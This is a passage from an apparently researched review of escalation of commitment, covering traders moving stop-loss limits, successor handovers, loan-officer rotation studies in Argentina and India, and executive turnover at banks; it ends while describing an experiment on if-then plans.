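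Traders' most common response to a losing position was to move the loss limit further away. A trader who had planned to accept a 10 percent loss might change the limit to 15 percent. When a position was making money, traders most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit.

These changes reversed the typical plan. After allowing for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit. Fewer than 40 percent of positions ended in a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

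New information might justify some of these changes, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because most positions were open too briefly for much to happen and traders treated gains and losses so differently. Brokerage records don't show what the traders believed, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which everyone knew the odds.

Participants could repeatedly bet 50 cents on a gamble that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. The bets had an average value of zero, so no plan could make or lose money on average. A plan could still change the pattern of results. Suppose one person stops after losing 50 cents or gaining $1.50, and another stops after gaining 50 cents or losing $1.50. If both can keep betting until they reach a limit, their prospects are:

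| Plan | Most likely result | Less likely result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early after losses | Lose $0.50 (75%) | Gain $1.50 (25%) | $0 |
| Stop early after gains | Gain $0.50 (75%) | Lose $1.50 (25%) | $0 |

When participants had to set binding limits before the first bet, more than 80 percent planned to stop early after losses, and the average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. Participants who decided one bet at a time were instead more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

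Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. People tend to give small chances too much weight, so a plan with a small chance of a large gain looks attractive at the start. After a loss, the chance to break even makes another bet tempting, so a person can abandon a plan they sincerely preferred beforehand.

### Limits that encourage people to take risks

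More people started betting when they could bind themselves to a limit, which suggests that some knew they might not follow their plans. In another version of the experiment, participants set limits that they could ignore. They were just as willing to start betting as people with binding limits, but most departed from their plans in much the same way as people who had no way to commit themselves.

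The non-binding limits therefore encouraged people to take a risk without doing much to contain it. Similarly, a company's board might approve a doubtful product launch only because the proposal includes a stopping rule. If the product manager can later ignore the rule, the company may be worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

The fair bets are an important limitation of the experiments as evidence about escalation, because someone who kept betting after a loss broke a plan but did not choose a worse average return. Heimer and colleagues argue, using a further experiment, that the original plans are a better guide to what people want. That argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the evidence favored stopping. Active private traders in the brokerage's market lose money on average, so the case for stopping is stronger there, although it applies to winning positions as well as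 losing ones.

A limit that nobody can revise holds by definition, but the experiments do not show that it leads to better decisions, and they are more useful as evidence about limits that people can revise. The brokerage's limits triggered sales automatically, but the traders had set them and could move them, so the automatic sales constrained only the traders who left their limits alone. Who can change a limit may matter more than whether it takes effect automatically.

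### From trading accounts to organizations

A trader knows the exact price of a position and can close it in seconds. Executives often rely on late, disputed estimates, and closing a product means dealing with contracts, staff and customers, so executives have more excuses than traders for continuing past a limit. If traders move their limits even when the figures are clear, executives will probably move theirs too.

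Organizations have an advantage over people trading alone, because they can separate the people who run a project from the people who can change its limits. A lone trader can always log in and move a stop-loss order, but a board can require a product manager to ask permission before changing a limit. The trading results provide little evidence of how well this works, since the traders had nobody to ask. If a board approved every request, an imposed limit would in effect become a stated one again.

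A mistaken stop can also do far more harm to a company than to a trader. A trader who regrets an automatic sale can usually buy back in at once, while a company that closes a product may lose its specialists and customers for good. Like most tests of remedies, the experiments with product managers cannot show how often limits would lead companies to close products they should have kept.

A self-executing limit can close many sound products because of measurement error alone. Suppose a sound product really has 30 percent of the market, but the company's quarterly estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each estimate has about a 16 percent chance of falling below a limit of 25 percent. The chance that at least one of the year's four estimates falls below the limit is about 50 percent, so the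 limit would close about half of all such products within a year.

The company could instead require two low estimates in a row before closing a product. The chance of closing the sound product within a year would then fall to about 7 percent, while a failing product with a true market share of 20 percent would still have a 93 percent chance of being closed. The company would have to wait at least one extra quarter to act. Clinical trials use statistical stopping rules to handle the same problem of repeated checks.

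## Experiments that hand the decision to someone else

If an organization doubts that its managers will keep to their own limits, it can give the decision to someone else. Staw and Ross recommended this in 1987, suggesting that organizations either replace the manager partway through a project or have one person decide to launch it and another decide whether to continue. Handing over the decision was among the most effective aids in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. A successor has no mistake of their own to justify, but their existing opinions of the project and of the person who started it can also affect the decision.

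### Praise and blame at an engineering firm

Dunegan and colleagues tested handover with 123 employees who had managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The firm's management helped design the scenario to resemble a decision the employees might face. Each participant played the general manager of one of the firm's divisions. Six months earlier, the division had authorized $100,000 for demonstrations and support staff to try to win a $1 million sale. It had since spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor.

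Half the participants read that they had authorized the money themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Some also read that the decision showed good judgment, while others read that it showed poor judgment and that the result could be seen as a disaster.

Everyone then chose between stopping, for a certain loss of $60,000, and spending the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average (0.8 × $100,000), which is $20,000 more than stopping. Participants also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would continue. The right answer is 40 percent, because the average amount recovered (0.4 × $100,000) then equals the $40,000 still to be spent.

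| Who authorized the spending | Verdict on that decision | Continued | Stopped | Lowest acceptable chance of success (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Good judgment | 21 (68%) | 10 | 29% |
| Participant | Poor judgment | 9 (31%) | 20 | 49% |
| Predecessor | Good judgment | 11 (39%) | 17 | 41% |
| Predecessor | Poor judgment | 15 (50%) | 15 | 40% |

Overall, the handover made little difference. Half of the responsible participants continued (30 of 60), compared with 45 percent of the successors (26 of 58). Five people did not answer. With groups of this size, the true effect could range from a 23-point reduction to a 13-point increase in the share who continued.

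The overall figures combine responsible managers who had been praised with those who had been blamed. Successors continued much less often than the praised managers but more often than the blamed ones, although the second gap could easily be due to chance. So a handover might help in a firm that reassures its managers, but have no effect or do some harm in a firm that criticizes them.

Staw and Ross had expected reassurance to make stopping easier, but praised managers persisted more than blamed managers did. They also rated the extra spending as less risky, though both groups saw the same odds. Perhaps they took the praise as a sign that the sale was still winnable. The researchers also worded the options differently for the two groups. Praised managers could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while blamed managers had to "accept a loss" of $60,000, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of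 the praise. But people usually gamble more when a choice is worded as a loss, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain why the blamed managers gambled less.

The last column contains the best argument for handover in this study. Successors required a chance of success very close to the correct 40 percent, whatever the verdict on their predecessor. Praised managers would accept much worse odds, and blamed managers wanted better ones. But the successors were accurate only on average. Their individual answers typically differed from that average by more than 20 percentage points, which helps explain why so many of them took a gamble with a 20 percent chance of success. Across all the groups, 14 people refused to name a figure because they would have spent the money whatever the odds.

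Dunegan and colleagues instead advised firms to keep the original managers and present disappointing interim results in a negative light. That would have reduced escalation in this scenario, but a manager who demands a 49 percent chance will turn down some gambles that are worth taking. Blame could also discourage people from reporting bad news. Staw and Ross had warned that people close to a project tend to pass on optimistic forecasts, and the experiment could not test for this problem because every participant received accurate information.

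### Newcomers do not stay new

Most of the other evidence for handover comes from experiments like Staw's, in which participants who inherit a choice act as the successors. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, successors held back even more money from successful divisions than from failing ones, so a company that changed decision-makers on every project might withdraw money from its best projects.

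In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested this question directly with two experiments that replicated and extended Staw's. FORRT records the outcome as mixed, and the researchers found no evidence of temporal stability in the first experiment. The mixed result adds to the doubts Białek and colleagues raised about the responsibility effect.

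The benefit of a handover may not last, because successors become responsible for decisions of their own. Suppose a new manager takes over a failing product in March and approves another $1 million for it. If the product is still failing in September, the manager now has that decision to defend. An experiment that ends after the successor's first choice cannot detect this problem, since it measures the handover only when it is most likely to work.

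On the other hand, the effect of personal responsibility on commitment, which handover is meant to counter, may also last. Schmidt (1996), a dissertation on review points in new product development, found that this effect did not diminish over a project. If that is right, a company that missed the chance for an early handover can still gain something from a late one.

### Successors who already favor the project

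A successor may have wanted the project from the start. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argue that such preferences explain the responsibility effect, because people mostly like what they chose themselves. In two experiments, people who inherited a decision they agreed with reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had made the decision themselves.

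A hypothetical example shows why this matters so much for handover. Suppose supporters of a struggling division would give it $12 million of a $20 million budget, while skeptics would give it $6 million. The people who chose the division are all supporters, so they give it $12 million. If half of their successors are supporters and half are skeptics, the successors give it $9 million on average. An experimenter would report a responsibility effect of $3 million, even though making the first choice did not change how much anyone invested.

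In this example, a company that picks the successor at random cuts the investment by $3 million on average. Picking another supporter leaves the investment unchanged, while picking a skeptic cuts it by $6 million. The larger cut is good only if the division is failing, because a skeptic would also underfund a sound one. But companies rarely pick at random. The obvious person to take over a product is someone who worked on it, and people who work on a product for years have often come to believe in it.

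The poker experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues suggest that preference is only part of the explanation. In the second experiment, 49 people each played 150 rounds. Before the game, they looked at the opening cards for every round and said whether they would invest. They then made the opening investment themselves in some rounds, while one of two computer advisers made it in the others. "Random" invested half the time regardless of the cards, and "Maximize" invested only when the odds were favorable. The participant always decided whether to pay for the final card, which was worth doing if the chance of losing was below two-thirds.

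Participants were more likely to pay if they had liked the opening cards, regardless of who had made the opening investment, which supports the preference account. But when the odds and the participant's preference were held constant, participants were still most willing to continue after their own investments, less willing after Maximize's, and least willing after Random's. So a handover may reduce persistence somewhat even when the successor likes the project.

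Participants also trusted an investment more when it came from the adviser who was a good decision-maker, even though they could see both players' cards and the adviser's skill told them nothing more about the odds. Doerflinger and colleagues think this may be a reasonable rule of thumb. In a company it often would be, since a capable predecessor may have known things that aren't in the files. But it would also lead a successor to keep a failing project going because a respected executive had launched it.

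### Reading the same evidence differently

Preferences may work by changing how people judge new information. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) separated how people select information after disappointing results from how they evaluate it. People responsible for the failing choice selected information much as others did, but they evaluated it with a bias toward reinvesting, which partly explained why they reinvested more.

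The researchers had expected this difference. People who want to be fair can make sure to read reports from both sides, but judging those reports evenly is harder. They scrutinize a report more closely when it contradicts their opinion, so they find more weaknesses in it, and they may not notice themselves doing this. Asking a committed manager to consult more sources is therefore unlikely to help much.

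A successor without the previous manager's attachment should read the evidence more evenly, but only if they see it in its original form. If the previous manager writes the handover report, they may present the favorable forecasts as findings and the unfavorable ones as questions about method, so the successor would start with a biased conclusion. None of these experiments tested this, since participants received their information from the researchers. The company can easily avoid this problem by giving the successor the raw sales figures and customer complaints before any summary of them.

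### Successors who identify with their predecessor

A successor could also become attached to the person who made the first decision. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) proposed that people who feel connected to a predecessor will justify the predecessor's mistake as though it were their own. They tested this in three experiments in which all the participants were undergraduates in the role of successor.

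In the first experiment, 55 students learned that a previous participant, "BG," had invested $5 million in a company's consumer division, which had since done worse than the company's other division. Some students had to imagine what BG had thought and felt when making the decision, while the rest had to stay objective. The students then divided another $10 million between the two divisions. Those who had imagined BG's perspective gave the failing division $5.29 million on average, compared with $3.87 million for the others (*d* = 0.58, *p* = 0.04).

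The instruction to be objective could have caused that gap by making students stricter, so the second experiment, with 54 students, compared perspective-taking with no instruction. Students saw a photograph of a young man called "NS" and wrote about a typical day in his life. Some were asked to try to see the world through his eyes as they wrote. They all then learned that NS had hired an employee whose first big project had run over budget and who had failed to secure an important contract. As the employee's new manager, each student decided on a pay raise and extra vacation days. Students who had taken NS's perspective were more generous (*d* = 0.59, *p* = 0.04).

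The third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known to ignore sunk costs. They wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone, and then made the same investment decision as in the first experiment, without learning anything about the predecessor. Students who had written about collaboration gave the failing division $5.45 million, while the others gave it $3.33 million (*d* = 0.96, *p* = 0.01). The collaboration group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the results of the predecessor's choice, as Gunia and colleagues expected if people were taking on someone else's failure.

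These samples are very small, and the first experiment's estimate is compatible with anything from almost no effect to more than a full standard deviation. It is also a little surprising that all three experiments found significant effects. If the true effect were 0.4 of a standard deviation, about the size of the responsibility effect in Dhanda and colleagues' replication, the first two experiments would each have had roughly a 30 percent chance of a significant result and the third about 20 percent, so all three would succeed about 2 percent of the time. Even if the true effects were as large as reported, all three would succeed only about a quarter of the time. A large replication could well find a much smaller effect.

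Another possible explanation is that thinking about another person's feelings, or about teamwork, made the connected students more inclined to share the money fairly or be kind to a struggling employee. They gave the failing division a little over half of the $10 million, which is close to an even split. The students' lower opinion of themselves in the third experiment favors the researchers' explanation, but 33 people are too few to settle it. The experiments also can't show whether a connected successor escalates as much as the original decision-maker would, because none of them included students who had made the first decision themselves.

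Still, the proposal is plausible, and it points to a problem with ordinary handovers. A conscientious successor meets the previous manager, listens to the project's history and tries to understand why each decision seemed right at the time, which is very close to what Gunia and colleagues asked their students to do. The researchers recommend bringing in outsiders with as little psychological connection to the predecessor as possible. Their example of an insider is Lyndon Johnson, who had been John Kennedy's running mate and inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam that grew to 537,000. Johnson had many other reasons to send troops, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

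### Keeping the original decision-maker

Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they know less about the project. Boulding and colleagues found a way to get better decisions from the person who already knows it. In several studies, they presented the information for the initial decision as a real option, which is a right to invest more later without an obligation to do so. For instance, a company that builds a small pilot plant is buying the right to build the full plant if the pilot goes well.

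A conventional proposal for a new product forecasts sales and profits, and a manager approves it because success looks likely. In real-options form, the same proposal asks for enough money to run a trial and explains that the results will determine whether spending more is worthwhile. If the trial goes badly, the manager already expects to make a decision then and knows which result it depends on.

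People who had received the initial information in this form later saw bad news about the crucial event as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found the reverse in the valve case, where liking a product could make people see a bad result as less negative or give it less weight. When the initial information came in this form, the person who had made the initial assessment was less likely to escalate than someone new, so Boulding and colleagues concluded that keeping the same decision-maker is better.

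This is the opposite of what two of the three researchers had helped to show in 1997, that a new decision-maker was one of the best remedies, but the findings are compatible. A manager who approved a product because they expected it to succeed has that judgment to defend when it fails, while one who approved a trial can stop after a bad result and still have been right to run it. A successor who arrives after the trial has not been prepared in this way to stop.

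Both Boulding and colleagues and Dunegan and colleagues recommend that firms keep the original manager, but the real-options approach seems a much better way to do that. People plan for bad news in advance, and nobody has to blame them when it comes. The main danger is that they will overreact. Treating a bad result as more negative and more important corrects a bias only if the manager would otherwise have taken it too lightly, and a noisy trial of a good product will sometimes produce a bad result. According to DFG's summary of Schulz-Hardt's project on remedies, decision-makers already withdraw too readily under some conditions.

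### What makes a successor independent

Not having made the original decision is a weak form of independence. A successor may still have supported the project, may have learned about it entirely from its manager, or may feel loyal to the person who launched it. The evidence is strongest for the successor's own preference, which affected decisions in both the experiments on the preference account and the poker game, which was played for real money. The evidence on loyalty is much weaker.

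A company could check candidates' preferences roughly as Doerflinger and colleagues did. Before revealing how a project has gone, it could show several possible successors the original proposal and ask whether they would have approved it. Those who strongly favored or opposed the project would probably be poor choices. Someone who found the decision close has less reason to try to prove the project right or wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, and it would work only for projects whose results aren't already widely known in the company.

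Power may matter more than any of these feelings. In the experiments by Dunegan, Gunia and Doerflinger and their colleagues, the predecessor was a fictional manager, an unknown student or a computer program, and had no influence over the successor's future. In a company, the person who launched the project may have been promoted and may now decide the successor's pay. Even a successor who was skeptical about the project would find that hard to ignore. Bank records offer some evidence on handovers between real colleagues, whose careers depended on how they handled one another's loans.

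Staw and Ross's second suggestion was to let the original manager continue to run the project while someone else decided whether to fund the next stage. Unlike a full handover, this would keep the person who knows the project best. The company could also bring in a different decision-maker for each stage, so that no one approved enough spending to become attached to the project. But the manager would still produce most of the information used in the decision, so the decision-maker would need a way to get the figures without going through the manager.

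## Bank loans judged by a new officer or a new executive

Bank lending offers a more realistic test than laboratory handovers, which last an hour and put nobody's career at risk. A bank records how much it lent, who managed the loan, and what its staff thought of the borrower's prospects from month to month. When the borrower gets into trouble, the person who has to admit it is often the one who recommended the loan. Banks also reassign staff, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how the loans are doing.

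Banks acknowledge bad loans mainly through provisions and write-offs. A provision is a deduction from profits to cover expected losses. A write-off removes a loan from the accounts because the bank no longer expects repayment. Executives have some freedom over the timing of both. They can also make a bad loan look healthy by lending a struggling borrower the money for its next payment, a practice known as evergreening.

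A bank can make a provision for a loss and still lend the borrower more, so admitting a loss isn't quite the same as de-escalation. But it is hard for a bank to stop supporting a borrower because of the risk while its own records describe the loan as sound.

### New executives at California banks

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested the responsibility effect with nine years of data from 132 California banks. They predicted that banks would give up on problem loans more readily after senior managers left. Executive turnover did predict both loan-loss provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover.

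The second result counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks recorded heavy losses and then dismissed the executives responsible. It doesn't rule out that directors suspected losses not yet in the accounts, replaced the chief executive, and told the new one to deal with the bad loans. In that case, the board's change of mind would have caused both the replacement and the later recording of losses.

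Executives may also leave because they know an investment has failed. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) models an executive who learns this before anyone else. Stopping the investment would reveal the mistake, so the executive continues it and moves to another company before the result becomes public. Data on more than 3,000 US firms from 1992 to 2018 are consistent with this model. After unplanned departures, firms reported weaker profits relative to their industry and began closing or selling parts of the business. The study found no significant link between these outcomes and planned successions or departures due to illness.

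That casts some doubt on the idea that a new person is enough. If successors cut failing operations just because they didn't start them, they should do so after planned successions too. Planned successors may be insiders who share their predecessors' views, or firms with orderly successions may have fewer failing operations to cut. Even so, the circumstances in which the predecessor left probably explain some of what looks like the successor's fresh judgment.

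A new executive may also want to record as many losses as possible at the start, while people still blame the predecessor, so that later profits look better. Accountants call this a "big bath." It would increase provisions and write-offs after a change of executive even if the newcomer judged the loans no better than the predecessor had.

### Executives who had to retire at 60

Studying government-owned banks in India avoids the first of these problems, because their chief executives must retire at 60 regardless of the bank's results. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 changes of chief executive at 21 of these banks between 2002 and 2013. The outgoing executive had no say in choosing a successor, who typically learned of the appointment only about a month in advance.

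The researchers compared each bank's first quarter under a new executive with its other quarters, and with other government-owned banks at the same time. They considered three motives that a new executive might have: the big bath, truth-telling (revealing the real state of the loans), and personal risk management (becoming cautious to avoid blame for loans that someone else made). The table compares what they expected under each motive with what they found.

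| | Provisions | Lending | Share price after first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big bath | Up | No change | No change |
| Truth-telling | Up | Down | Up |
| Personal risk management | Up | Down | Down |
| **Result** | **Up 8.5%** | **Down 7%** | **Down 1.7%** |

Provisions rose from an average of 13 percent of income to about 14.1 percent in the new executive's first quarter, a relative increase of 8.5 percent, and did not move unusually in the surrounding quarters. Lending was about 44 billion rupees lower over the first year. That is 7 percent of the median bank's loans but only about 4 percent of the average bank's, because a few very large banks raise the average.

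Sarkar and colleagues favor the third motive, personal risk management. In their account, new executives cannot easily tell which of their predecessors' loans are sound, so they set more money aside and lend less across the board. Government-owned companies outside banking showed no comparable change in profits when their chief executives changed. This fits the account if newcomers can assess a factory more easily than a loan book.

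To see whether new executives were ending evergreening, they also used 44,316 records of bank-borrower relationships to check whether these executives were especially likely to drop the kinds of borrower that banks tend to prop up. Long-standing customers, loss-making firms and firms in sectors that the government told banks to support were no more likely than others to lose their loans. Large firms were, if anything, slightly less likely to.

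If that is right, the new officers and executives were more cautious without distinguishing much between failing and sound borrowers. In the poker experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues, players who had not made the earlier investments were also more likely to quit rounds that were worth playing. A bank that lends less to everyone will waste less money on failing borrowers, but it will also turn away sound ones.

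The fall in the share price when new executives announced their first results may not show that the executives were being dishonest. The researchers read it that way because earlier studies found that investors welcome honest provisions, but investors might also sell because they have just learned that the loans are worse than they thought.

The case against a big bath depends heavily on whether the extra provisions anticipated real losses. *CEO turnover and earnings management in banks*, a 2014 draft of the study, reported that increases in bad loans did not follow the extra provisions. The published version found a small link. Provisions normally had a slight negative relationship with the next quarter's bad loans, and in a new executive's first quarter the relationship rose to about zero. That change is in the direction expected if the provisions anticipated losses, but it falls well short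 of showing that new executives foresaw which loans would fail.

A big bath in the first quarter may even help an executive's later career. The 16 executives who obtained a company directorship within two years of retiring had gained more, on average, from a low starting point for profits than the 43 who did not. But the difference was only weakly significant, and more ambitious executives may both manage their results and seek directorships.

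A change of executive does seem to cause a bank to set aside more for bad loans, since the retirement rule rules out most other explanations. The Indian results therefore strengthen that part of the California finding, but they make it much less clear that the new executives judged those loans better.

### Loan officers who knew when a successor was coming

A natural experiment at a lower level of a bank gives much clearer evidence of better judgment. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina, who between them managed loans to 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month. The officer was therefore grading loans that reflected on the officer's own work. (The figures here come from this working paper. The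 abstract of the article that Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) published under the same title gives the same main conclusions.)

The bank's policy recommended that no officer manage the same firm for more than three years. The chance of reassignment was below 5 percent a month for the first two and a half years. Fifty-eight percent of the pairings that reached month 34 ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the officer and firm were first paired, not on how well the firm was doing, and officers could anticipate it. Ordinary reassignments would have been a poor test, because the bank often moved a firm to a specialist after the firm defaulted.

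The researchers also had to determine whether an officer was reporting more honestly or the firm's finances were getting worse. Argentina's central bank kept a register of the ratings that every bank gave each borrower, and the median firm in the sample borrowed from seven banks. If a firm's finances got worse, its other lenders should have noticed too. So the researchers measured how much an officer's rating added to the other banks' ratings in predicting default.

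Ratings ran from 1 for the safest firms to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for firms already in default or foreclosure. If the ratings meant anything, firms rated 2 should default more often than firms rated 1. The gap between them, after allowing for the other banks' ratings, changed over the course of a pairing:

| Time since officer and firm were paired | Extra chance of default within a year for firms rated 2 |
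|---|---|
| End of first year | 20 percentage points |
| End of second year | 0 |
| End of third year, with rotation near | 28 percentage points |

Imagine 100 firms rated 1 and 100 rated 2 that all look the same to other banks. At the end of the second year, about the same number would default in each group, so the officer's rating would not help predict defaults. A year later, about 28 more firms would default in the group rated 2 than in the group rated 1.

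The errors were mostly overly favorable ratings. Over the first two years, officers increasingly gave good ratings to firms that later defaulted, then downgraded those firms in the third year. A separate rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements and other checkable information, showed no such pattern. Officers therefore seem to have had the information all along, or at least to have kept collecting the checkable part.

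Before the date when rotation was most likely, the ratings of officers who stayed with a firm beyond three years improved just as much as those of officers whom the bank did move. No successor replaced the officers who stayed, so the prospect of one was enough to improve their ratings.

With better ratings, the bank's lending cuts followed downgrades more closely in the year before rotation, but its total lending to these firms rose. The working paper estimates the increase at 41 percent relative to the firms' borrowing elsewhere. The bank could now distinguish sound firms from risky ones, so it had less reason to hold back from all of them. In India, by contrast, new chief executives reduced lending. An organization worried about false stops should much prefer the Argentine result, although it comes from a single bank and only from pairings that lasted at least 33 months.

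### Why officers confessed before they were caught

Officers had good reason to hide bad news. Hertzberg and colleagues could not see what the bank paid its officers, so they measured each officer's standing by the number of firms and the value of the loans he or she managed. Officers who downgraded a firm in their third year of handling it went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. Downgrading a firm soon after taking it over did no detectable harm to an officer's standing. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) found similar pressure among nearly 1,500 corporate bankers, who were more likely to leave their bank after a default, bankruptcy or downgrade among their loans.

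An officer's portfolio shrank more when a successor downgraded a firm just after rotation than when the officer had disclosed the problem. The reduction was two to four times as large according to the working paper's introduction and four to five times as large according to its detailed results, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Officers behaved as though they knew that disclosure was less harmful to them, since downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the likely rotation date as in the six months after it.

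A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the threat can work. In it, half of the officers are skilled. Loans turn out well 70 percent of the time for skilled officers and 30 percent of the time for unskilled ones. If a loan goes bad, a skilled officer has a 65 percent chance of noticing, and an unskilled one 35 percent. The bank can't see skill directly, so it judges officers by what they and their successors report.

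| What happens to the bad news | Bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| The officer reports it | 44% |
| The officer hides it, and there is no successor | 50% |
| The officer hides it, and a successor reports it | 19% |
| The officer hides it, and the successor misses it | 59% |

An officer who reports a bad loan loses only a little, because the loan suggests poor lending but noticing it suggests careful monitoring. Without a successor, the officer still does better by hiding it. If there is a successor with an even chance of noticing the problem, hiding it leaves the officer with an average of 39 percent, compared with 44 percent for reporting it, so reporting becomes the better choice.

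The same reasoning implies that the threat of exposure won't change every officer's behavior. If good lending reveals much more about skill than good monitoring does, officers will prefer to risk it. People with established reputations also have less to gain or lose from one report. In the Argentine data, the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and downgrades didn't noticeably affect their careers.

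### Judging afresh and expecting to be judged

Successors can therefore reduce escalation by judging a commitment afresh, and predecessors who expect that review can be led to report bad news sooner. Laboratory tests of handover have concentrated on fresh judgment, but the best evidence from a working organization, the Argentine study, mainly supports the effect of expecting a successor's review.

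The two mechanisms differ in when bad news comes out. Fresh judgment should produce a surge of it after a handover, as in the California and Indian banks. If incumbents expect a successor to expose them, most of it should come out before the handover, leaving the successor little to add. A researcher who counted only the downgrades that new officers made in Argentina would have concluded that rotation achieved almost nothing.

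The expectation of a successor did not have the same effect on Indian chief executives, who had known their retirement dates for years. Sarkar and colleagues found no increase in provisions in an executive's final quarter. Their explanation would be that the outgoing executives had little to disclose, since the change came from the newcomers' caution. Another possibility is that retiring executives had less to fear from exposure. In Argentina, all but one of the loan officers still worked for the bank at the end of the seven-year sample, so the bank could hold an old failure against them. An organization that lets managers leave with their reputations settled may lose much of the benefit of a later review.

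Since much of the effect comes from the threat of rotation, Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that organizations could rotate people at random. An officer who might be taken off a firm's account at any time would have less opportunity to hide a problem for two years and report it in the third. The bank could also move fewer people and so lose less knowledge in handovers.

That loss can be serious. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information, increased their risk and lowered their performance, especially when they lost experienced loan officers. Rotation should do less harm than turnover because officers who change desks take less knowledge with them than those who leave the bank, but a new officer still has to get to know each borrower.

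### When a successor cannot check the work

Rotation can even make decisions worse. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied a public-sector bank in India that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers made crop loans to farmers, who repaid in a single payment after 12 months. So an officer who approved a loan in the third year would usually have left the branch before anyone knew whether the farmer could repay.

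Loans made near the end of an officer's expected time at a branch were more likely to default. Compared with earlier loans, the probability of default was 10 percent higher for loans made in the last six months, 18 percent higher for the last three months, and 22 percent higher for the final month.

The results probably differed from Argentina's because a new officer in India could prove less. The Argentine firms had financial statements and made regular interest payments, so a new officer could show that a problem had existed before the handover. The Indian farmers kept no accounts, and officers relied on impressions of their honesty and circumstances. If a farmer defaulted, the first officer could blame poor supervision and the second could blame poor selection. Neither had much reason to take care, because the bank couldn't tell who was at fault.

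Part of the Indian evidence directly supports this explanation. The bank did have reliable records of whether farmers had repaid earlier loans, and this was the one thing a successor could verify. Near the end of their time at a branch, officers became *less* likely to lend to people who had defaulted before, as we would expect if they thought a successor would check. The overall quality of their lending still fell.

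Bhowal and colleagues considered whether the defaults came from new officers learning the job or from broken relationships with borrowers. Some loans that should have passed to a new officer stayed with the original one because a transfer was late. These loans also did worse than loans that nobody had expected to change hands. The original officers seem to have chosen borrowers less carefully when they expected to be transferred.

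### Officers who avoided the trigger

The Argentine and Indian banks rotated officers on a schedule. An organization could instead intervene only when a project gets into trouble, which would leave good projects alone. But somebody would have to report the trouble, and that person may not want the intervention.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that increased monitoring and new decision-makers reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some officers resisted downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would lead the organization to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. The researchers call this intervention avoidance.

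This can make an intervention look better than it is. In a hypothetical bank, 100 borrowers are deteriorating. Without any special rule, officers downgrade 80 of them and keep lending too much to 40 of those 80 and to all 20 of the others, which makes 60 cases of escalation. The bank then starts giving every downgraded borrower a new officer. The original officers now downgrade only 60 borrowers so that they can keep the other 40. Escalation occurs with 15 of the 60 downgraded borrowers and with all 40 of the others, or 55 in total. Anyone who studied only the downgraded borrowers would see escalation fall from 50 percent to 25 percent, although the overall rate fell only from 60 percent to 55 percent.

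In lending and elsewhere, people who can influence the measure that triggers an intervention have a reason to keep it from reaching the trigger point. Officials can reset the cost baseline of a US weapons program to avoid a breach, for example. A bank could prevent the loan officer from influencing the trigger by basing it on missed payments, other banks' ratings or a computer's calculation. But these measures omit much of what the officer knows, and a missed payment is often a late sign of trouble.

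An officer can't postpone a fixed date by giving a borrower a better rating. But a bank that relied only on a three-year rule could leave a loan that went bad in its sixth month with the same officer for another two and a half years.

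## Scheduled reviews and plans to reconsider

A fixed rotation date guarantees that someone new will look at a loan, but it doesn't settle what they should do if the loan looks bad. Anyone preparing for bad news can plan either to stop or to reconsider when a certain signal arrives. Planning to stop leaves less room for excuses, while planning to reconsider allows for the chance that the signal is misleading. But the person reconsidering may badly want to continue.

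Psychologists have tested both scheduled reviews and plans to reconsider using if-then plans, called implementation intentions. An ordinary goal specifies a result, such as using the best strategy. An if-then plan links a situation to a response, in the form "if I get bad feedback, then I will do X." In theory, rehearsing the link makes the situation easier to notice and the response almost automatic, so people need less willpower to act when they would rather not.

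### Planning to switch or planning to evaluate

*Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared the two kinds of plan with 183 participants at the University of Hamburg. Each participant took a general knowledge test and chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at once. Everyone then justified their choice in writing, because earlier research suggested that this makes people reluctant to abandon it.

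Some participants went straight to the test. Others first repeated to themselves the goal of working only with the best strategy. Two other groups repeated this goal and also planned what to do if they got disappointing feedback. One group planned to switch strategy, and the other planned to "think about how things have been going with my strategy."

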